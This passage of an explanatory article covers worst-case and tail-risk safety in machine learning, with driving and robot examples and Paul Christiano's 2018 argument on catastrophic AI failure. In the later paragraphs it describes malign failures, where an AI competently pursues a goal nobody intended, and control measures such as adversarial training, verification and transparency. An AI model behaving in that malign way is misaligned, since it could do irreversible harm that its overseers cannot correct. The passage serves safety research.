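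Risk measures are also used in other parts of the system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adjusts a perception system's output with a risk function that rises as the car nears an unsafe state. With this adjustment, the car stayed safe in more combinations of road, weather and controller, but not in all. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses CVaR to train a robot that moves through crowds.

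### Why a smaller observed tail is not a guarantee

Penalising failures in training doesn't always reduce them. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving planner with two versions of a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. Neither version lowered the average risk on 12,146 test scenes. One reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 204 to 201, but raised the number in which the car left the permitted area from 497 to 522. These differences are small enough to be chance. Doubling the weight of scenes in which the planner did clearly worse than the human driver worked a little better, raising the overall score from 85.9 to 86.5 out of 100.

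Even when the largest errors shrink, the improvement may be limited to examples the developers have already seen. A network with enough parameters can memorize the worst thousand training examples and still fail on a new unusual one. Developers need fresh data to test for this, and the rule of three limits what those data can show.

The risk function also relies on assumptions. In the aircraft study, it treats the chance of missing the other aircraft as depending only on the current situation, not on whether the detector missed it a moment ago. Like the crash estimates described earlier, it can therefore understate the danger of a long run of misses. Corso and colleagues state that their methods do not guarantee safety and that the resulting systems still need separate testing.

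### When one failure is too many

An average is easiest to defend as a target when losses are limited and spread over many trials. Operators can learn from a crash and improve the fleet. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), argued in 2018 that powerful AI may not allow this kind of learning. If such a system can quickly do irreversible damage, it must never fail *too badly*, even in new conditions or with small probability, so good average performance on its training distribution is not enough.

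Christiano separates benign failures, in which a system handles a strange situation incompetently, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, and he concentrates on the malign ones.

Christiano proposes three techniques. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the first system on those inputs. Verification tries to prove that no such input exists. Transparency means examining a network's internal workings for signs of how it would behave in other conditions. He thinks all three would work much better if the overseer judging the system were considerably smarter than the system. He also considers the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods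 might be impossible.

One reader objected that adversarial training has to find every kind of failure, that nobody can write down what verification should prove, and that transparency adds safety without guaranteeing it. The reader also expected verification to need far more computation than training. Christiano answered that it might not if the property to prove is easy to satisfy compared with the task the system has to learn, and the reader agreed that the amount of computation was not a clear obstacle.

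The National Academies concluded in 2025 that existing verification methods can't scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. The proofs in the 2026 competition described earlier also start from a precise statement of what the network must do, and no one has written such a statement for "never cause a catastrophe".
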